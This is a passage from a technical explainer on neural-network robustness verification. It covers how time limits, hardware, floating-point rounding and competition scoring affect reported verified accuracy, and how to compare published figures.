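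A longer limit can't help runs that fail for reasons other than time, and these may also be common. In the study of C verifiers, only about 43% of the inconclusive results were labeled "timeout". Another 17% were memory failures, and the remaining 40% were "unknown" results or errors, often because the tool did not support a mathematical function. Some of the errors were also timeouts, because CBMC reports a timeout as an error. For the tool 2LS, 894 of 898 inconclusive results were "unknown".

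Even the part of the curve before T does not always show what a shorter limit would have produced. On two of the MNIST networks that Kaulen and colleagues tested, α,β-CROWN was configured to spend up to the first 40% of its time limit tightening its bounds with a mixed-integer solver. That stage lasts up to 240 seconds with a 600-second limit, but with the same setting and a 300-second limit it would last only up to 120 seconds, so the verifier would treat some images differently. The verdicts from the first 300 seconds of a 600-second run therefore give only an approximation of L(300) and U(300). With a longer limit, the verifier could even miss a verdict because the stage that would have reached it starts later.

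### What the clock covers

Tjeng and colleagues set a limit of 1,200 seconds, and Xiao and colleagues, using the same verifier, usually set 120 seconds. Both limits cover only solving the equations and exclude building them, which can be most of the work because it includes finding the bounds on every ReLU.

For the larger "+RS" network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Xiao and colleagues report an average solving time of 20.14 seconds and an average building time of 401.72 seconds. The total averages about seven minutes per image, so a reader would be wrong to assume that the two-minute limit covers the whole run.

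Whether the time limit includes building time can change which network has the higher verified accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the larger "+RS" network has a verified accuracy of 95.60%, though measured on fewer images, and the smaller one has 94.33%. The 120-second limit excluded building, which took an average of 157 seconds for the larger network and 5 seconds for the smaller. Had it been included, the larger network would probably have lost most of its proofs, while the smaller would have kept nearly all of them.

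A limit on solving alone also favours tools that do more of their work while building. Tjeng and colleagues tested this division of labour by removing one feature of their verifier at a time, on the LP_d-CNN_A network at ε = 0.1:

| Version | Average building time | Average solving time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 0% |
| Bounds that ignore the perturbation radius | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 0.47% |
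| Same limit above and below zero for each ReLU | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 3.00% |

The second version computes its bounds over all valid images instead of the small box around each image. This shortens building but makes solving about 700 times slower. The third version averages 77 minutes per image despite a nominal limit of 20 minutes.

The second version also takes 3,593 seconds to compute bounds that it reuses on every image, and its averages leave this time out. This adds 0.36 seconds per image over 10,000 images, but 36 seconds over 100. Papers should report such shared computation time separately, since per-image timings don't include it.

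Average times and time limits in the same paper may cover different stages of verification. In their main results, Tjeng and colleagues report an average of 3.52 seconds for the full verifier, including building. At that rate, the 10,000 images take almost ten hours, which matches the paper's reported total of about ten hours on eight processors. Solving alone would account for only 13 minutes.

Time limits also differ in whether they count elapsed time or processor time. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 600 seconds of elapsed time per image. Manino and colleagues allowed 900 seconds of processor time and up to four cores, so a program that kept all four busy would reach the limit in 225 seconds of elapsed time. Readers need to know which kind of time a paper counted before comparing limits, even if the machines are identical.

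### Average times that include timeouts

If t_i is the time that point i really needs, most papers report the average

M(T) = (1/N) · Σ min(t_i, T),

where each timeout counts as T seconds. Xiao and colleagues say explicitly that they calculate it this way. The result is never larger than the true average, and it is smaller whenever any point has timed out.

For their adversarially trained MNIST network, the average of 2,970 seconds over 100 images comes mostly from the 77 timeouts, which contributed 277,200 of the total 297,043 seconds at 3,600 seconds each. The other 23 images took about 863 seconds each. The published average would be the same even if each of the 77 had really needed ten hours, in which case the true average would be about 27,900 seconds, or almost eight hours.

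The same table gives an average of 21.99 seconds for a second network, trained with a penalty on large weights. The first network's average is 135 times higher, but the second network had a limit of only 120 seconds. Under that limit, the first network's average would have been at most 120 seconds and the ratio at most 5.5. Neither 135 nor 5.5 is the ratio of the true averages.

Timeouts also affect reported speed-ups when both networks have the same limit. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the control network averaged 6.43 seconds and the "+RS" network 0.49, which makes "+RS" 13 times faster. But 287 images timed out on the control and only 5 on "+RS". If each of these images had needed 1,200 seconds, the averages would be 37.4 and 1.03 seconds, and "+RS" would be 36 times faster. The published speed-up is probably too low because the limit cut off far more of the control network's running time.

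### Medians, penalised averages and survival estimates

The median is the simplest alternative. It is exact if more than half of the points finish within T, because the true times of the slow points don't affect it. For the adversarially trained network, only 23 of 100 images finished, so we know only that the median exceeds 3,600 seconds. The median also doesn't measure the tail, which determines how many points stay undecided. Adv-MLP_B and Adv-CNN_A both have a median of zero nodes, but the solver settled every image for Adv-MLP_B and left 300 undecided for Adv-CNN_A.

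A penalised average runtime (PAR) counts each timeout as a multiple of T, usually 2T (PAR2) or 10T (PAR10). For the 100 images above, PAR2 is about 5,700 seconds and PAR10 about 27,900. Treating either as an estimate of the true average means assuming that the timed-out points need 2T or 10T on average, which is impossible to check from the data. The scores are more useful for ranking tools run on the same points with the same limit, where the penalty is a choice about how heavily to count a timeout. Even then, a quick tool that often times out can rank first under PAR2 but not under PAR10.

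Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for studies where some patients are still alive at the end, treats a timeout as a censored time. The verifier would have needed more than T, by an unknown amount. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of points still undecided at time t is

S(t) = Π (1 − d_j/n_j),

with one factor for each time t_j up to t at which verdicts arrive. Here d_j is the number of verdicts at that time and n_j the number of runs still going just before it.

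If all runs have the same time limit and nothing else interrupts them, this estimate is just the observed undecided share. It is useful when runs are cut off at different times. Suppose 60 of 100 runs reach a verdict within a minute, a power failure then stops 20 of the others, and 10 of the remaining 20 reach a verdict within ten minutes. The estimated undecided share at ten minutes is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so about 80% of the points would have had a verdict without the power failure. The sandwich interval must still use the 70 actual verdicts.

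The method assumes that the runs that stop early are no harder than those that continue. This may be true when a power failure stops them, but it usually isn't when they run out of memory, because hard points tend to produce large search trees.

Proofs and counterexamples also need separate treatment. Suppose a verifier immediately finds counterexamples for 30 of 100 points and later proves 35 of the other 70 robust. An analyst who treats the 30 points as interrupted proofs will estimate that 50% of all points (35 of 70) are provable by then. The correct share is 35%, because a point with a counterexample can't be proved robust.

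To estimate times beyond T, an analyst has to fit an assumed distribution, such as a Weibull or log-normal. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether times past the last observation still follow that distribution. The fit can help with planning a longer run, but it can't tighten L or U, because predicting that the verifier will finish doesn't prove whether an input is robust.

### Raising the limit in rounds

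When the total time budget is fixed, it is more efficient to run every point with a short limit first than to give each one the full limit straight away. The undecided points can then be rerun with a longer limit each round until the budget runs out. This settles the easy points early, and every round ends with a valid interval for robust accuracy.

On the Marabou benchmark, a first round of ten seconds per image would take at most 1.4 hours for all 500 images, whereas the full run with α,β-CROWN took 51.7 hours. The first round would settle nearly every image that the verifiers could settle in 600 seconds.

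If the verifier can pause and resume, raising the limit in rounds wastes no time. If it has to start again, the limit can be doubled each round. For a point that needs more than the first limit, the failed rounds then add up to less than twice the time the point needs, so the total is less than three times that time. The comparison with a single long run is less clear for a tool whose strategy depends on its time limit, because its last round may do different work from that run.

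### Stopping runs that look hopeless

Kaulen and colleagues tried to save the time verifiers spend on runs that will time out. Every ten seconds, a classifier estimates the probability that the run will exceed the 600-second limit. If the estimate exceeds a threshold θ, the run stops and the point stays undecided.

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. Its inputs include the initial bounds, the number of unstable ReLUs and how close an attack came to success. It also uses values that change during the run, such as the number of open cases, the share of cases already proved and the current lower bound on the margin. For α,β-CROWN, the size of the search tree and the current lower bound were generally the most useful inputs.

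In tests on 11 benchmarks with up to three verifiers each, the method needed 36% of the original computing time on average with θ = 0.99. Among runs still going after ten seconds, the method stopped 84% of those that would have timed out and 5% of those that would have finished. The largest loss was 10 verdicts, when α,β-CROWN settled 969 images of one MNIST benchmark instead of 979.

A lower threshold saves more time and loses more verdicts:

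| Verifier and benchmark | No early stopping | θ = 0.99 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou | 193 in 51.7 h | 192 in 2.5 h | 192 in 1.7 h | 188 in 1.1 h |
| α,β-CROWN, five-layer MNIST network | 868 in 31.4 h | 868 in 22.0 h | 864 in 18.9 h | 840 in 15.1 h |
| VeriNet, Tiny ImageNet | 356 in 29.5 h | 354 in 19.4 h | 349 in 8.2 h | 309 in 3.9 h |

If the method stops a run by mistake, it leaves a point undecided that the verifier would have settled. The interval becomes wider but stays valid, because a mistaken stop can't produce a false verdict. However, the running times are no longer suitable for a survival estimate, because the method is designed to stop the hardest runs.

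The 64% saving excludes the time spent on the full-length runs used to train the classifiers. The researchers simulated early stopping on runs they had already recorded in full, and they trained each classifier on four fifths of a benchmark's images. Someone with no recorded runs who ran four fifths of the images in full and used the classifier only on the rest would save about 13%. Fitting the classifier takes less than a quarter of a second. The method is worthwhile when one set of full-length runs serves many later runs. The study trained a separate classifier for each verifier and benchmark, so it doesn't show whether a classifier works on a new network.

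### Verifying several images together

Another way to save time is to share work between images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier built on the one by Tjeng and colleagues. BaVerLy groups images that have the same predicted class and activate similar sets of ReLUs. It analyses each image's box separately up to an intermediate layer, then makes one solver query about the remaining layers for the whole group.

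If the solver finds that no input from any of the boxes can change the class, every image in the group is robust. Otherwise the solver identifies one image that might not be robust, and BaVerLy analyses it separately while the others continue together. That image may still be robust, because joining the boxes can introduce counterexamples that no real input produces. BaVerLy learns suitable group sizes while running, up to a maximum of four or eight images in the main experiments.

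Where the images are merged greatly affects how many can be settled in a given time. BaVerLy reached a verdict on all 98 correctly classified images in that set in 1.36 hours, while a variant that merged the boxes at the input proved at most two images robust in ten hours.

On sets of 100 images from the same class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying one image at a time. The largest speed-up was on a fully connected MNIST network, where the total time fell from 23.6 to 5.75 hours. On the first 100 test images, which mix all ten classes and so have fewer similar images to group, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times faster. Both methods settled every image, so timeouts do not distort these speed-ups. The networks were small, with at most 7,144 ReLUs, and the gains may not carry over to much larger ones.

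Grouping changes what a per-image time limit means, because several images share one run. If a group reaches its limit, all its images remain undecided until the verifier retries them separately. It therefore makes more sense to plot L and U against total computing time than against T.

### Choosing the limit after seeing the results

For a single network, extending the time limit after looking at the results is safe. A proof remains valid however the researcher chose T, so every L(T) and U(T) is valid for the tested points. For a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval is also safe if it runs from the lower limit on the proved share to the upper limit on the unbroken share. This interval never widens as T grows, and it always contains the interval that a complete set of verdicts would give. Stopping at a convenient T therefore cannot make it miss the robust accuracy more often than the complete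 one would.

The choice of time limit matters more when comparing two networks, because their L(T) curves can cross. Suppose network A has a verified accuracy of 55% at 10 seconds, 58% at 100 and 60% at 1,000, while network B has 45%, 58% and 66%. Someone could favor either network by publishing only the 10-second or only the 1,000-second results. The published figures would be correct, but they would not show that the ranking depends on T.

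The same problem affects significance tests on verified accuracy. A researcher who tries five limits and reports only the one where A is significantly ahead has had five chances of a false positive. Running the verifier longer on only one network's undecided points also biases the comparison, even though it makes that network's interval more accurate.

Changing the time limit can work against the researchers' own claim. Xiao and colleagues gave their adversarially trained network 30 times the usual limit, which favoured the slow baseline they were comparing with their other training methods. They state the different limit and the smaller sample next to the result.

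A researcher can avoid most of these problems by choosing T from a small trial on images outside the test sample and using the same T for every network. Publishing the verdict and running time for each image lets readers calculate L and U at any shorter limit and see where two curves cross. If the tool adjusts its strategy to the time limit, the researcher should publish separate runs at two or three limits instead.

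## How hardware and arithmetic change the result

A time limit sets how many seconds a verifier may spend on a point, but how much it searches in that time depends on the machine and the software. A faster machine can therefore raise the verified accuracy of the same network. The machine can also change individual verdicts, because two computers may round numbers differently.

### What a second buys

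In branch and bound, most of the computation goes into bounding the open cases. A processor with 64 cores can bound up to 64 cases at once. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound a whole batch in one pass, often in little more time than a single case takes. Neither helps much on an easy point, which never has enough open cases to use the parallel capacity.

On hard points, even a large speed-up may add only a few levels of splitting. If each further level takes twice as much work, a machine that is 64 times faster completes only about six more levels in the same time.

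A GPU's memory limits how many cases it can process in one batch, and larger networks leave room for fewer. The developer of Agate, one of the verifiers that Ladner and colleagues evaluated in the 2026 competition, had to reduce the batch size for large networks. With smaller batches, the same GPU processes fewer cases per second.

Researchers can also run several test points in parallel. Eight images sharing a 64-core machine get about eight cores each, so a limit of 100 seconds of elapsed time allows each image roughly an eighth of the processor work it would get alone. The evaluation finishes sooner, but more images may time out. A limit on processor time would correct for this on a CPU, though it wouldn't include work on the GPU.

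Software determines how much of the machine a verifier uses. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT, a verifier that originally explored one branch at a time. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended it into VeriStable, which explores many branches in parallel. In the 2024 paper's tests, which used the same machine and a 900-second limit throughout, NeuralSAT settled 4 of 51 hard MNIST problems. Adding parallel search alone raised the count to 14, and also checking during the search whether more ReLUs had become stable raised it to 38.

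A newer version of a verifier can prove fewer properties than an older one. The NeuralSAT paper compares the 2021 and 2022 versions of the verifier Marabou on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. On the same machine with the same time limit, the 2021 version proved 138 properties and the 2022 version proved 97.

NeuralSAT's results differ between the two papers, although both describe the same machine and use the same limit on four shared sets of problems. Its proofs on those sets rose from 353 to 367 and its counterexamples fell from 136 to 135, while the counts for the other tools did not change. The most likely explanation is that NeuralSAT changed. Settings also affect results. In the VeriStable paper, Duong and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN performed poorly on the hard MNIST problems with its default configuration, so they switched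 to one written for another MNIST benchmark.

### Counting branches or scaling the limit

A limit on the number of cases a verifier may examine would be the same on any machine, but it would favour tools that do more work on each case. One tool may bound a case with a few matrix multiplications, while another solves a linear program. VeriStable's stability checks take extra time on some cases to leave fewer cases overall, and a limit on cases would not count that extra time.

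Branch counts can also understate an important improvement. NeuralSAT sometimes restarts its search while keeping a record of the combinations of ReLU states it has ruled out. On 60 hard CIFAR-10 problems, restarts raised the number settled within 1,800 seconds from 38 to 58, but the median number of branching decisions fell by only 9%.

Branch counts can depend on hardware. In one experiment, NeuralSAT restarted after 300 branches or 50 seconds, whichever came first. A machine too slow to reach 300 branches in 50 seconds restarts earlier in the search and may then explore a different tree. Branch counts are most useful for comparing two versions of one tool that spend about the same time per case.

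Another option is to scale the time limit by the relative speed of the two machines, but each verifier needs its own scaling factor. Suppose the new machine has an identical CPU and a GPU four times as fast. A verifier that spent 90% of its time on GPU work becomes about 3.1 times faster, and one that spent 10% becomes only 1.08 times faster. To match 300 seconds on the old machine, the first needs 98 seconds and the second 278. A single limit for both would give the first more search than before, the second less, or both. The factor can also vary between networks, since a small network may not use the faster GPU's full capacity.

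### Equal-cost machines and the competition's limits

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, equalises the price of the hardware instead of its speed. Kaulen and colleagues describe how each team in 2025 chose one of three machines that cost about the same to rent from Amazon Web Services (AWS):

| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100 with 16 GB |
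| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G with 24 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |

Four of the seven ranked tools ran on the g5 machine and three on the m5. No team chose the p3. Comparing tools at equal cost helps a user who wants to know which one does the most for a given rental budget. It is less useful for comparing algorithms, because the ranking depends on Amazon's prices and on how well each team matched its tool to a machine. PyRAT, for example, ran on the m5 in 2025 and on the g5 in 2026, so a change in its results between those years could come from the hardware, the software or both.

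The competition caps each benchmark's total time at six hours, so the limit its proposer sets for each problem often depends on how many problems have to fit. ACAS Xu has 186 problems, which originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition gave each one 116 seconds, for a total just under six hours. A "timeout" on ACAS Xu may therefore mean only that the tool needed more than 116 seconds. safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, has 1,080 problems at 20 seconds each, which is exactly six hours.

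The organisers also correct for the time a tool takes to start. They run each tool on trivial networks, treat its shortest time as overhead and adjust its time limits accordingly. In 2025, the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. Without the correction, a 20-second limit on safeNLP would have left NNV 5.8 seconds to verify and nnenum 19.1. On ACAS Xu, the same overhead would have taken only about an eighth of NNV's time. The correction doesn't remove the extra time a tool needs to load a very large network, because the test networks are trivial.

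### What changed in 2026

The 2026 competition kept the three machines, the six-hour rule and the overhead correction, and ranked thirteen tools. Ten ran on the g5 machine, three on the m5 and again none on the p3. CORA's overhead fell from 10.9 seconds to 1.0, while SobolBox's rose from 2.7 to 7.4. Overhead across all tools ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds.

Ladner and colleagues restate the six-hour cap, but two benchmarks in their table have total limits of 15.0 and 11.5 hours. The organisers published their evaluation platform, so a team can run the same procedure on its own server. This reproduces the software environment but not the speed of the machines.

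In one new benchmark, the time limit changed after the problems had been chosen. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each network, he then selected four images that took up to 100 seconds, three that took between 100 and 1,000, and three that timed out. The competition allowed six hours for these 60 problems, an average of 360 seconds each. An image that took 800 seconds in Kaulen's run would probably time out unless the competition machine was more than twice as fast.

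Results for a deliberately simple tool suggest that extra computing power raises the lower end of a sandwich interval more than it lowers the upper end. SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then an incomplete bounding method without branching, found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs in the regular track on the m5 machine. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs on the g5. SuperSimple therefore found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple had no results, and these benchmarks also test properties other than robustness. Still, most known counterexamples seem to need little search, while most proofs need much more.

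### Carrying limits over to another machine

The NeuralSAT and VeriStable papers both run problems from the 2022 competition on the researchers' own machine, which has a 64-core processor, 128 GB of memory and an RTX 4090 GPU with 24 GB. The competition's time limits varied by problem, from 30 seconds to more than 20 minutes according to the VeriStable paper.

The NeuralSAT paper uses a 900-second limit for every competition problem. The researchers chose this limit by trying several on their own machine instead of converting each of the competition's limits. With 900 seconds, the existing tools scored about as well as they had in the competition. The paper allows 1,800 seconds for its own set of 60 hard CIFAR-10 problems.

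The comparison within each study is fairer because every tool had the same machine and time limit. Matching the older tools' earlier scores also makes it less likely that the limit was too short for them, which could have made a new verifier look better than it was.

However, tools with similar scores can differ in how many problems they prove, refute or leave undecided. In both papers, a proof earns 10 points and a counterexample earns 1. On a set of 90 MNIST problems, MN-BaB and the 2021 version of Marabou both scored 370. MN-BaB found 36 proofs and 10 counterexamples, leaving 44 problems undecided. Marabou found 35 proofs and 20 counterexamples, leaving 35 undecided. A limit that reproduces a tool's old score could still produce a different sandwich interval, especially at the upper end.

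The match also covers only problems from the competition. The hard CIFAR-10 and MNIST sets were new and had no earlier scores to match, and the researchers chose the limits of 1,800 and 900 seconds themselves. They had also filtered out easy problems by running two verifiers for 20 seconds on the CIFAR-10 candidates and 200 seconds on the MNIST ones, so a slower machine could have left more problems in each set.

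To evaluate NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues ran each problem three times and reported the median result, which makes a ranking less sensitive to chance variation. For a sandwich interval, pooling the verdicts from all three runs is better than taking the median.

### How rounding changes a verdict

The theory of complete verifiers assumes exact arithmetic, but neural networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Each operation rounds its result, so the order of the operations can matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A CPU and a GPU may add the terms of a layer in different orders and produce slightly different class scores. If the margin at an input is close to zero, it can be positive on one machine and negative on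 the other.

The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues give an example where it does in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15, it returns 15/16, or 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, the exact result is slightly higher. But 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the denominator rounds up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381, and the division returns 0.93749994, which is lower than the result for x = 15. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the program, even if it is correct for the mathematical function.

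Errors like this can accumulate over many layers, and some fast convolution methods add further differences. Manino and colleagues report that these discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that neural-network verifiers produce. Some accelerators use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which can widen the gap between the network a researcher verified and the program someone runs.

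"Robust accuracy" can refer either to the network in exact arithmetic or to one implementation of it. The two figures differ if rounding changes the class somewhere in the box around a test point. If a paper verifies the exact network but attacks a 32-bit implementation, its lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy describe slightly different functions.

### What a tiny tolerance did to the 2025 scores

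Some counterexamples submitted to the 2025 competition violated the property on the machine where the verifier had found them, but not when the organisers ran the same inputs in their own environment.

They therefore published two sets of results. In one, a counterexample had to violate the property in their environment with no tolerance. In the other, they accepted it if it came within 10⁻⁶ of doing so. For the main track, Kaulen and colleagues report:

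| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, 10⁻⁶ tolerance | Proofs counted as correct | Results counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 1,493 → 1,493 | 0 → 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 1,382 → 1,370 | 5 → 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 1,074 → 1,072 | 0 → 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 926 → 908 | 2 → 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 747 → 728 | 0 → 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 810 → 810 | 0 → 0 |
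| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,122 → 740 | 55 → 437 |

With the tolerance, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, mostly because of the changes shown in the last two columns. For every tool, the number of proofs counted as correct fell by exactly as much as the number of wrong results rose. The tolerance made more counterexamples acceptable, and these contradicted proofs from other tools. A tool lost 150 points for each contradicted proof instead of gaining 10. NNV had 19 such proofs and nnenum had none.

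A proof that loses points in this way may still be correct. Suppose the smallest margin anywhere in the box is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The network is robust there, so a proof of robustness is correct. But an input with this margin is within 10⁻⁶ of violating the property, so it counts as a valid counterexample under the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues recognise this problem in their report on the 2026 competition. Relaxing the constraints changes the question, so two contradictory answers can both count as correct.

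In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on a counterexample's input, which must now lie exactly within the allowed region. They run the network on that input on a CPU with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is fully valid and overrules any proof that contradicts it. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof.

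This is a sensible compromise for scoring, but the second kind of counterexample should not lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. If there is no other evidence about a point, it should remain undecided. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the software fixed makes the check reproducible but still dependent on the implementation, so an input very close to the boundary could fail under a different one.

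### How wrong verdicts break the interval

A false proof declares a point robust although a counterexample exists. It adds to V, the number of proved points, and can raise the lower bound above the true robust accuracy. A false counterexample is an input that the network classifies correctly or that lies outside the box. It adds to B, the number of broken points, and can reduce the upper bound below the true robust accuracy.

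Suppose v of the V proofs are for points that are not robust, b of the B points with reported counterexamples are really robust, and r of the Q undecided points are robust. The number of robust points is then

R = V − v + b + r.

The true value falls below the interval if b + r is less than v, and above it if b + r is greater than v + Q.

Suppose a verifier returns 600 proofs, 390 counterexamples and 10 undecided points on 1,000 points, so the reported interval is 60% to 61%. If 15 of the proofs are false and all the counterexamples are valid, at most 595 points are robust, and the true value is below the interval. If there were still 600 proofs but 150 undecided points, the 15 false proofs would put the true value below the interval only if fewer than 15 of the undecided points were robust.

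False verdicts are more likely to make a narrow interval wrong than a wide one. If no inputs are undecided, a single false proof makes the published figure wrong unless a false counterexample cancels it. A reader who assumes at most v false proofs and b false counterexamples can use the wider interval from (V − v)/N to 1 − (B − b)/N.

The competition's counts of wrong results don't provide a reliable value for v. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they mark a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise it counts as correct, even if the method that produced it can't prove anything. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs and reports that a property holds if its search finds no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet without the tolerance, 1,122 of them still counted as correct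 in 2025. NNV also has a mode that offers only probabilistic guarantees, and neither kind of result should be included in a verified accuracy.

### Test problems with known answers

False proofs are easier to catch on problems designed to have a known answer. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, in which every problem has a counterexample, some of them deliberately hard for attacks such as PGD to find. A verifier that reports a proof on any of these problems probably has a bug. The 2026 edition included 60 such problems.

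SAT ReLU, another synthetic benchmark, has 50 problems with a counterexample and 50 without. Each problem encodes a logical formula, already known to be satisfiable or not, as a small ReLU network with one hidden layer. A counterexample exists exactly when some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. The benchmark can therefore reveal both false proofs and false counterexamples, whereas SoundnessBench tests only for false proofs.

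Passing these tests is reassuring but doesn't show that a verifier's other proofs are correct. A bug may appear only with a layer type that the test networks don't contain, and a rounding error may matter only where the margin is extremely small.

### Replaying counterexamples

Replaying a counterexample means confirming that the counterexample lies in the box and running the network on it again. The checker should compute the class scores independently instead of relying on those in the verifier's output. The competition does this because some tools left out the scores or gave values that differed from the organisers'.

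Replaying counterexamples can catch false ones even when there are many. In 2026, a last-minute bug caused Agate to output invalid counterexamples, and the organisers counted 955 of its results as wrong or missing a counterexample. A study of robust accuracy that accepted such claims without checking them could report an upper bound that is far too low.

Two programs can disagree about whether an input is in the box, because a radius of 8/255 has no exact binary representation and they may compute slightly different edges. An attack can avoid this by staying slightly inside the box. It can also keep searching after its first success until the margin is clearly negative, for example below −0.001, so that small rounding differences won't reverse the verdict. Kaulen and colleagues suggest more research on finding counterexamples that hold across different hardware. Such counterexamples may not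 exist if the margin is only slightly negative even at the worst point in the box.

### Higher precision and safe rounding

Recomputing a doubtful margin with 64-bit numbers usually gives the sign it has in exact arithmetic, because each operation has a relative rounding error of only up to about 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. A program that runs the network with 32-bit numbers may still get the opposite sign, so the replay should use the arithmetic of whichever network the paper makes its claim about.

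α,β-CROWN can run with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Higher precision makes false proofs caused by rounding less likely but doesn't rule them out. A verifier can avoid them by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes the bounds slightly looser but ensures that they still contain the exact values. PyRAT's developers say it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU.

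The most direct approach is to verify the program that will run, including every rounding step, but the tools for this are still weak. In Manino and colleagues' study of C verifiers, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11% of the test programs and incorrect ones for 3% on average, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

### Checking proofs

A proof of robustness is harder to check than a counterexample because there is no single input to replay. But the verifier can output a certificate that lists the cases it split the problem into and the inequalities that prove robustness in each case. A much simpler program can then check the certificate.

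For the toy network from the beginning, the certificate that the output y is always below 0.6 is short. It lists the two cases, x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0, and the inequalities that limit y to 0 in the first case and to at most 1/2 in the second, including the straight-line upper bound on the second ReLU.

A checker has to confirm that the two cases cover all allowed inputs, that the upper bound on the second ReLU is valid, and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the answer. It also doesn't have to search for splits, so its code can be much shorter than the verifier's and easier to trust.

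Certificates grow with the search tree, so a proof with millions of cases takes a lot of storage and checking time. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, but the 2025 and 2026 reports both describe making them mandatory as a longer-term goal.

A correct certificate applies only to the network in exact arithmetic unless it also accounts for rounding in the program that runs the network. One way to cover the program is to prove that the margin always exceeds some positive δ rather than just zero. If an error analysis shows that rounding can never change the margin by more than δ, the program also correctly classifies every allowed input within the box that the proof covers. This stricter test can lower the verified accuracy, because points whose smallest margin is between zero and δ no longer pass.

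## Reading published verified accuracies side by side

Readers usually see a verified accuracy in a table, next to figures from earlier papers. The figures share a column heading, but they may come from different images, radii, verifiers and time limits. To compare two rows, a reader has to find out which of these differ and which row each difference favours.

### The footnotes of one table

Xiao and colleagues compare their "+RS" networks with the best networks of three other groups, led by Wong, Dvijotham and Mirman. Those groups prove robustness with relaxations, which are incomplete methods, while Xiao and colleagues use a complete verifier with a time limit. Their footnotes list more differences:

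- Mirman and colleagues tested 500 images instead of all 10,000.
- In the rows for 8/255, Dvijotham's and Mirman's groups used ε = 0.03, which is 7.65/255.
- In the rows for 2/255, Mirman's group used ε = 0.007, which is 1.785/255.
- Xiao and colleagues verified their own larger "+RS" networks on only the first 1,000 images.

The smaller radii favour the other groups. Proofs carry over only to smaller boxes, and counterexamples only to larger ones. The PGD accuracy of 32.72% for Dvijotham's network is therefore still a valid upper bound at 8/255, but its verified accuracy of 26.67% is not a valid lower bound there. The proofs for "+RS" carry over to 7.65/255, but its counterexamples may not. The table does not have both bounds needed to show that Dvijotham's network is more robust at either radius.

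The mismatch in radius probably matters little here, if its effect is roughly estimated. Dvijotham's network classifies 48.64% of unaltered images correctly, and its verified accuracy at radius 7.65/255 is about 22 percentage points lower. If the decline is steady, the remaining 0.35/255 would lower verified accuracy by about one more point. It would have to fall by almost four points to reach the upper bound of 22.74% for "+RS".

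In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues propose avoiding such mismatches by searching for each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which the network provably still classifies the image correctly. A reader with the list of critical values could work out the robust accuracy at 7.65/255, 8/255 or any other radius. However, the search needs several verifier runs per image, and timeouts leave some critical values known only roughly. On some CIFAR-10 networks, Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required too much computation to produce dependable results.

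The sample of 500 images does not systematically favour any method, but it adds a margin of error of up to four points. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mirman's network has a verified accuracy of 82.00% and "+RS" has 80.68%. If the 500 images behave like a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for Mirman's figure is 78.4% to 85.1%, so either method could verify more images on the full test set. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless describe their result at this radius as the best so far.

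The comparison puts the other groups at a disadvantage because their figures rely on relaxations alone. Xiao and colleagues didn't run their verifier on the other groups' networks, and pooling its proofs with the existing ones could only have raised those figures. But they picked the best single network from each group, which favours the others.

Checking whether either network's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound gives these results for "+RS" and each of its competitors:

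| Data and radius | Other group | Their verified accuracy | "+RS" verified accuracy | More robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong | 96.33% | 94.33% | Wong's, by at least 1.95 points |
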